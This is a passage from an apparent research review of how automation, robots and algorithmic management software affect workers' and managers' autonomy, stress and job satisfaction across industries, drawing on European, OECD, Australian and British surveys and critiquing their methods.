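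The findings are also associations, so the robots may not have caused the changes in management. A growing firm may buy robots and reorganise its management at the same time, and a new chief executive could be responsible for both. Employees may also need less supervision because they have taken on more decisions themselves, as the British machine operators did when they began repairing faults.

AI may reduce the need for coordination in a similar way. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that software developers who adopted AI moved time from project management to technical work and worked more autonomously. Some of this evidence comes from open-source projects, where contributors can easily change what they do. According to the review, traditional companies have often changed little about how they organise work, even where individuals became more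 productive. In the call-centre study, fewer customers asked for a manager once agents had AI, which could give managers more time for coaching or leave the company with more managers than it needs.

### Managers who introduce a robot

Somebody has to introduce automation before it can save managers any work. Forsgren and colleagues studied this process in two Swedish municipalities that had put medicine robots in elderly people's homes. The robot releases a packaged dose at the right time and uses sounds, lights and spoken instructions to remind the person to take it. The researchers interviewed 31 people, including eight first-line managers, three higher-level managers and 17 nurses and care workers.

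The robot replaced many visits in which staff had handed out medicine, but it created a chain of responsibilities. Nurses are still mainly responsible for distributing the medicine, and they delegate refilling and alarm response to care workers. This requires agreement on who goes when an alarm sounds and what happens if nobody is free. Interviewees valued managers who coordinated across groups and passed on feedback about how the robots were working.

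Some leaders communicated a positive attitude without being actively involved, which doesn't determine who responds to alarms. Both municipalities had received extra state support as models for others, so managers elsewhere may have less help with the same work.

These interviews and the Canadian data may reflect different stages of robot adoption. Managers could have more to coordinate when a robot arrives and less to check once it runs reliably.

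### How many employees answer to software

Two large surveys asked European workers themselves. AIM-WORK, a telephone survey by the European Commission's research centre, reached 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, report its main results. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU's agency for working conditions, uses a separate survey from 2024:

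| What software does | AIM-WORK | Eurofound |
|---|---|---|
| Sets working hours | 24% | 10% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% | 18% |
| Monitors performance | – | 19% |
| Awards points or prizes | 13% | – |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% | – |
| Gives instructions for doing the work | 10% | – |
| Can cancel shifts after low ratings | 7% | – |
| Sets the pace of work | 5% | – |
| Allocates work by customer ratings | 4% | – |

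The surveys give fairly similar figures for task allocation but not for working hours. AIM-WORK asked whether a digital device automatically allocates people's rosters or shifts, while Eurofound measured whether a computer program determines their hours. Someone whose manager writes the roster and publishes it in an app might say yes to the first question but would be less likely to say yes to the second. Eurofound's lower figure is probably closer to the share of employees whose manager has handed rostering over to software.

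AIM-WORK counts monitoring separately from algorithmic management. Software records the working hours of 37% of workers. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* (2025), by three of the survey's researchers, adds that employers monitor the calls or emails of 12%.

People who use only a mobile device at work report the most algorithmic management. They report an average of 1.6 of AIM-WORK's eight practices, compared with 0.9 for people who use only a computer. Many mobile-only workers do physical work away from a desk, where a supervisor could not easily monitor them before they carried a phone.

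### A small average and a larger effect on a few

Across the EU, algorithmic management is only very weakly related to working conditions. In AIM-WORK, the number of algorithmic management practices a worker reports has a correlation of −0.05 with autonomy and 0.01 with stress. The correlation with autonomy accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in autonomy between workers.

The picture changes when Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues look at combinations of practices. They distinguish two kinds of monitoring, of people's physical presence (for example by camera or GPS) and of their activity on computers. They also distinguish algorithmic direction, which covers shifts, tasks, instructions and pace, from algorithmic evaluation, which covers rankings, rewards and ratings. This table shows how far four groups of workers who use digital tools are from the average of all workers, in standard deviations.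 The figures for the office and manual combinations are averages of smaller groups, weighted by size:

| Combination | Share of workers | Stress | Autonomy | Flexible hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four practices | 23% | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Office: activity monitoring and evaluation | 9% | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Manual: physical monitoring and direction | 7% | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
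| All four practices | 2% | +0.21 | −0.27 | −0.20 |

Workers subject to all four practices have about 0.35 standard deviations less autonomy than those subject to none, a small-to-medium difference. They are only 2% of the workforce, so they barely affect the overall correlation, but they still number three or four million. Office workers whom software both monitors and evaluates are slightly less stressed than average.

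The software probably doesn't cause the whole difference. These averages don't adjust for occupation or country, and workers subject to all four practices earn 0.44 standard deviations less than average. Low-paid manual jobs often gave people little autonomy even before employers added any software.

*Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani, 2026) analysed specific practices in the same survey. Overall, workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, were less able to take breaks and reported more work-related stress. These disadvantages tended to accumulate as workers faced more practices, which fits the pattern in the table. Results varied widely between practices and countries.

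### Being told what to do and being watched

The two surveys seem to disagree about which practice is worst. Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani found the strongest links with lost discretion and more intense work where software directs how people do tasks and how fast. Eurofound, which defines job strain as demands that exceed resources, found that strain was most strongly linked to software used for scheduling and performance monitoring, and least strongly to software that allocates tasks.

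However, allocating a task is different from directing how someone does it. A repair technician whose phone names the next customer can still decide how to mend the boiler, while a warehouse worker whose headset dictates and times each step decides almost nothing. Eurofound measured only allocation, so its result does not rule out serious harm from software that controls method and pace.

In Eurofound's data, automated task allocation was the strongest predictor of employees reporting that technology had created some of their tasks, removed others and led to more interaction with colleagues. A job can therefore change a lot without putting much more strain on the employee.

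Performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and wellbeing. It also seemed to worsen the effects of job strain slightly. Monitored employees in strained jobs reported more exhaustion, more work-family conflict and less engagement than the separate effects of monitoring and strain would predict. Automated scheduling seemed to reduce the effects of strain slightly, but this result was only marginally significant.

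Monitoring could be harder to bear than task allocation because, like the extra responsibility in the drilling-machine study, it makes the consequences of lapses worse without giving workers a way to avoid them. It can also take away workers' discretion, as it did for American truck drivers when electronic logs replaced paper ones. But employers may choose to monitor jobs that already have tight targets and high pressure, and a survey that interviews each person once can't rule this out.

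### Why the harm differs between workplaces

Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, also used AIM-WORK and found that some forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work. These links appeared almost only in central and eastern EU countries. In western countries, job quality was generally similar with or without the technology. The researchers conclude that labour market institutions, such as collective bargaining, are key to preventing harm.

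The kind of work may explain part of this contrast, because physical monitoring and direction are more often combined in the east, where manufacturing employs more people. But Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues point out that Germany also has a large manufacturing sector and little of this combination. They cite case studies in which German works councils, which represent employees within a company, limited what software could monitor and control. The German example supports the institutional explanation, but countries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to single out one cause.

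Algorithmic management sometimes harms Western workers too. *Computer in command* (Jensen and Nørgaard, 2024) surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, in areas such as warehousing and telemarketing. Software managed 76% of them in at least one way. Those who faced more algorithmic management reported less autonomy, more work and stress, less trust between staff and managers, lower motivation and job satisfaction, and more worry about losing their jobs. The survey concentrated on work where these systems are common, so it could easily find harm that would not show up in a national average.

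The harm depended on how the workplace was run. Where employees had a lot of influence and managers made decisions openly, algorithmic management was not associated with lower job satisfaction, autonomy or trust. Jensen and Nørgaard argue, however, that monitoring and control can become intensive enough to harm the working environment even where employees have a lot of influence.

Employee influence may not fully explain the result. Employers who consult their staff may also buy less intrusive systems, pay better or set more reasonable targets. Employees who trust their managers may rate both their influence and their job more highly. Unions and organisations linked to the labour movement supported the research and have an interest in showing that employee influence works, although that doesn't make the result wrong.

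Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested consultation using a laboratory simulation of an algorithmic management system. Workers at three German manufacturers took part in the simulation, and the system's settings could change both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

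The experiment shows that people with different interests can find such a compromise when they can try out the options, but not that the compromise would last through a busy season or a change of management. Milanez calls for tests with more people, sectors and countries. German firms with works councils also have more practice at this kind of negotiation than most firms.

### Why managers and employees give different accounts

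Managers mostly say that these tools improve their decisions and often their jobs, while employees who face many of them report less autonomy and more stress. Both can be right, because the software moves information and control from employees to managers. The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* warns that such systems give employers information that employees lack, which weakens employees' bargaining power. In the care home, a manager who can see every carer's response times has better feedback on her own work, but the carers have a new reason to hurry.

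Having a choice about using the system probably matters too. A manager can often ignore a recommendation or decide when to look at a dashboard, but the employee concerned usually can't switch the system off. Self-determination theory would predict different effects on their motivation, even if both thought the system was accurate. Managers who lose that choice may react more like employees. People who imagined leading a team with a talking AI that kept offering good ideas unasked expected to feel less autonomous and less accountable.

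Many managers both use management software and are managed by it. For example, a shop manager may use one program to schedule her staff while head office uses another to rank her shop against others. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues caution that when managers in AIM-WORK report algorithmic management, it is unclear whether they mean software that manages them or software they use to manage others. The OECD asked managers about the tools their firms provide, so its findings mostly reflect managers' perspective as users.

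The surveys also measure different things. A roster that gives a carer three short shifts instead of two long ones can match staff to demand better. The manager would call that a better decision, and the carer would complain about it. Some managers recognise the problem, since more than a quarter of those using the tools doubted that workers' health was protected enough.

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different people. The OECD study covered managers in six countries, two of them outside Europe, and counted tools as basic as electronic time records. AIM-WORK found the clearest harm among the 2% of workers who face every kind of monitoring and control. A manager whose firm only records hours and a warehouse worker whose headset sets her pace can give different accounts that are both accurate. To find out how far the two sides actually disagree, researchers would have to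 question managers and their own staff about the same system, before and after the firm introduces it.

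## Comparisons across industries

The evidence does not consistently show that automation is better or worse for employees' wellbeing in manufacturing and transport than in other industries. The clearest difference is that automation relieves manual workers of physical effort, which office work did not require. Many other contrasts, such as the one between bored train drivers and overloaded office workers, come from separate studies that measured different things. A few studies used the same measure in several industries, so their comparisons are fairer.

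### AI in finance and manufacturing

In early 2022, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries in Europe and North America. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke) reports that workers and employers were generally very positive about how AI affected performance and working conditions. *Reaping and Sharing the Benefits of AI in the Workforce* (Pearson, 2025) reports that, across the two industries combined, 79% of workers said AI had improved their performance and 63% said they enjoyed their job more.

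According to the technology news site DIGIT, 54% of finance workers in the survey said AI had improved their mental health and 49% said it had improved their physical health, compared with 55% and 65% in manufacturing. If the survey had at least 200 AI users in each industry, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points, and the gap in physical health is 16 points. A real difference is plausible because factory workers face more physical strain and danger, which AI could reduce. In case studies described in OECD's *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, workers often said that AI helped them use machines more safely.

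The gap between the industries is more trustworthy than the percentages. AI seems unlikely to have improved the physical health of nearly half the finance workers, who mostly sit at desks. Some people who liked AI may have given favourable answers to every question, which would raise the figures in both industries.

Most workers also said that AI gave them more control over the order of their tasks. The effect on pace seems to depend on what the AI does. According to DIGIT, workers often reported more intense work and less human contact where AI monitored or assessed people. A companion OECD study, also called *The impact of AI on the workplace*, covered nearly 100 workplaces in the same two industries. It found that employers had reorganised jobs more often than they had cut them, and that AI had made some work less tedious.

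The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026, with more than 22,000 workers, 8,000 employers and a wider range of industries. The first brief, *The employment impact of AI* (1 December 2026), covers employment and job security. It found no widespread job losses due to AI, but a greater risk for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and those at large firms. An article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), reports that 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff over the past year and 11% had reduced it. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so these figures don't show that AI creates jobs. Many workers still worry about their job security, although more than 70% of employers expect no cuts.

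### Automatable jobs in Australia and Britain

Two panel studies cover more industries, but they measure how automatable jobs are rather than whether they have been automated. Both compare the same worker at different times, so their estimates come from people who moved between more and less automatable jobs.

*People versus Machines* (Lordan and Stringer, 2022) used Australian data from 2001 to 2018 and classed occupations with many routine tasks as automatable. *Automation risk and subjective wellbeing in the UK* (Zheng, Rohenkohl and colleagues, 2024) followed 32,468 employees between 2009 and 2022 and classed the quarter of occupations with the highest Frey and Osborne scores as highly automatable.

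The table shows how workers' wellbeing differed when they were in an automatable job. The Australian figures are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean better wellbeing. The British figures show the change, in percentage points, in the share of workers satisfied with their job. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Industry | Mental health, Australia | Life satisfaction, Australia | Job satisfaction, Britain |
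|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | +0.08* | +0.05 | −7.5* |
| Transport | +0.15* | +0.03 | −13.0* |
| Construction | +0.16* | −0.04 | −6.3 |
| Retail (all trade in Britain) | +0.17* | −0.11 | −2.3 |
| Finance | −0.02 | −0.06 | −3.6 |
| Services | −0.04 | −0.03 | −4.1* |
| Public administration | −0.01 | −0.07* | – |
| Farming | – | – | −34.5 |
| Mining | – | – | +7.5 |

The Australian estimates for manufacturing, transport, construction and retail are all positive, and higher scores mean better mental health. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports a small "detrimental" effect on mental health and life satisfaction in some industries, particularly manufacturing. The same claim appears in the abstract of the journal version, *People versus machines*.

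Lordan and Stringer base their conclusion partly on separate estimates for people who moved into and out of automatable jobs. In construction, the estimates are 0.08 for people who moved in and 0.28 for people who moved out. Lordan and Stringer interpret the second figure as an improvement in mental health after leaving automatable work. If that were right, the combined estimate should be below 0.08, but it is 0.16. The figures make more sense if people had better mental health while they were in the automatable job.

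None of these links remained when Lordan and Stringer looked at wellbeing a year later, which they take as a sign that people adapt. Their sample also included only people who had a job in every year of the study, so it leaves out anyone who became unemployed, including those whom automation may have harmed most.

In Britain, about 79% of employees were satisfied with their job, and working in a highly automatable job lowered this share by 4.9 points on average. Excluding farming, where the estimate was very uncertain, the drop was largest in transport. It was 9 points larger there than in services, which is a bigger difference than chance would usually produce. The difference of about 3 points between manufacturing and services could easily be chance. Life satisfaction was not significantly related to automatability in any industry.

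The British study provides almost no evidence about farming and mining. Its farming estimate is based on 161 workers and is compatible with anything from a fall of 71 points to a rise of 2. Its mining sample was even smaller, and the Australian study left both industries out.

Transport workers in automatable jobs had better mental health in Australia but lower job satisfaction in Britain. These results can both be right because mental health and job satisfaction can diverge. Nazareno and Schiff found that Americans in automatable jobs had less stress but were no more satisfied. In both Australia and Britain, workers in automatable jobs were more satisfied with their free time, but they were less satisfied with their income in Britain and with their employment opportunities in Australia. The Australian and British studies classified jobs differently, so the contrast may partly reflect which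 occupations each one counted.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that job insecurity explains the lower job satisfaction. Blasco et al. (2024), who studied automation and mental health, likewise point to fear of losing a job or having to learn new skills or change jobs. But the British result for transport may only mean that people liked certain kinds of transport job less, whether or not they feared automation.

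### What IT staff, restaurant workers and doctors expect

Workers' expectations also differ between industries. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in early 2024 about their current jobs and about a future in which they worked with an AI of their own choosing. Eight worked in IT, eight in restaurants and eight as doctors. The table shows how many in each group expected certain changes:

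| Expected change | IT workers | Restaurant staff | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter working hours | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| At least as much autonomy | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Less mentally stimulating work | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Less recognition | 2 | 4 | 4 |

IT workers expected to stay in control because they would adapt the AI to their own needs, and one pointed out that somebody has to be legally accountable. Half the doctors thought AI would make some of their decisions. One doctor said that colleagues earn respect by remembering details others have missed, and that they would lose this way of earning it if an AI gave everyone the same reminder. Most of the eight restaurant staff expected to work the same hours, since AI doesn't determine when customers arrive. All of them expected their social standing to rise because people would know they could work with AI.

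The paper's summary overstates the differences between the groups. It reports that IT workers and doctors expected their social image to suffer, but five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight doctors expected no change. Ghosh and colleagues counted a group as expecting a decline if its answers were split between "no change" and "worse".

Occupation also overlapped with region and experience with AI. Six of the doctors worked in Asia, while seven of the restaurant staff worked in Europe. All the IT workers already used AI at work, but few of the others did. The doctors worked 50 to 75 hours a week and described severe staff shortages, so their hopes for shorter hours may have more to do with understaffing than with medicine. These hopes may also be too optimistic, since AI scribes have reduced exhaustion more consistently than they have saved time.

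### Six kinds of work side by side

Technology both adds and removes tasks. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* found that 40% of workers in the EU said technology had added tasks to their job, while 30% said it had removed some. The next table compares the main changes in six kinds of work. It brings together studies with very different designs, so a difference between two rows is not necessarily a difference between two industries:

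| Kind of work | Tasks removed | Tasks added | Responsibility | Autonomy | Strain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Handling, assembly and manual control | Monitoring and sometimes fault repair | Greater when operators repair faults, smaller when specialists do | Rises or falls with job design, with a small average fall where robots spread | Little average change, but more when errors are costly | Moderate: small before-and-after studies and large surveys |
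| Transport | Controlling speed or steering | Watching displays and taking over after faults | Drivers remain responsible for safety but make fewer decisions | Probably lower, but rarely measured | Too little to do for drivers, more work in control rooms | Moderate for attention and workload, weak for job satisfaction |
| Farming and mining | Attaching milking cups, driving underground | Checking data, fetching cows, answering alarms | Round the clock for farm owners, shared with controllers in mines | More flexible hours for owners, unknown for employees | Less physical strain, mixed effects on mental stress | Moderate for farm owners, weak for employees and miners |
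| Care and public services | Calculations, some night checks, writing notes | Checking drafts and decisions, looking after machines | Staff still answer for notes and many decisions | No clear change among caseworkers | Less exhaustion with AI scribes, slightly more work for caseworkers | Good for scribes over a few months, weak for the rest |
| Office work | Some email, drafting and routine replies | Checking AI output, sometimes colleagues' tasks | Usually the same duties, but people may feel less ownership | Little direct evidence | Less evening email in one trial, overload at one company | Good for time use, weak for long-term wellbeing |
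| Management | Rostering, assigning and monitoring work | Interpreting data, handling exceptions | Harder to trace when software decides | Often higher for managers, lower for employees under many controls | Rarely measured for managers, higher for heavily controlled employees | Weak: mostly one-off surveys |

### Which differences survive

The best-supported difference between industries is that automation brings more physical relief in manual work. The OECD asked finance and factory workers the same question in the same year, so the gap can't be due to differences in timing or in the outcome measured. The Dutch study of milking robots found a similar benefit. But the benefit depends on the machine taking over a physical task. A factory worker whose job speeds up because of automation may have more strain on the hands and shoulders.

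The contrast between boredom in transport and overload in offices has more to do with the technology than with the industry. Both problems occur within transport, where automation can leave train drivers with too little to do and control-room or warehouse staff with too much. A clerk who watches reliable payment software all day could be as bored as a train driver. The workload seems to depend on how often someone has to intervene and how many systems each person supervises.

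Farming may look better for autonomy than factory work because the farmers chose their own robots, while factory workers had to accept their employer's decisions. Without measurements of hired milkers' autonomy, we cannot tell whether farm employees fare better than factory employees. In the OECD surveys, training and consultation were associated with better outcomes, which suggests that workers' influence also matters within an industry. But firms that consult their staff may be better employers in other ways too.

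Education is a less convincing explanation. Capgemini's *AI and Work* cites OECD data showing that AI users with degrees were more likely than those without to report gains in enjoyment and mental health. If education drove the differences between industries, finance workers should have reported more improvement in mental health than factory workers, who are less likely to have degrees, but they didn't. In Britain, working in a highly automatable job lowered job satisfaction more among graduates (6.5 points) than among other employees (4.3 points). Education therefore seems to affect individuals' experiences, but it doesn't consistently favour office work.

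Bargaining power is harder to rule out as an explanation. The best evidence that AI makes work less exhausting comes from doctors, who are difficult to replace and could choose whether to use the AI scribe. Those at UCLA didn't use it in most visits. Call-centre agents or care workers with the same software might have to use it every time and see more customers or patients as a result. The scribe results may therefore reflect doctors' bargaining power as much as the nature of care work.

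The period matters because much of the factory research dates from the 1980s and 1990s, while most of the office trials tested AI in the 2020s. The 2018 Finnish survey avoids this problem, and it found lower job satisfaction in workplaces with robots among both industrial workers and office and retail staff. That counts against a general advantage for office work, although the survey covered robots and not the AI tools that office staff now use.

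Results can depend on which outcome is measured, even within one dataset. In the British panel, transport stands out for job satisfaction but not for life satisfaction. The Australian panel shows better mental health in automatable transport jobs but no clear difference in life satisfaction. Differences in the outcomes measured may also explain why care workers appear to benefit while factory workers appear to lose out. The scribe trials measured exhaustion over a few months, while the main European robot study measured meaning and autonomy across whole industries. Nobody has yet measured exhaustion in the same way among doctors who get a scribe and factory workers who get a robot.
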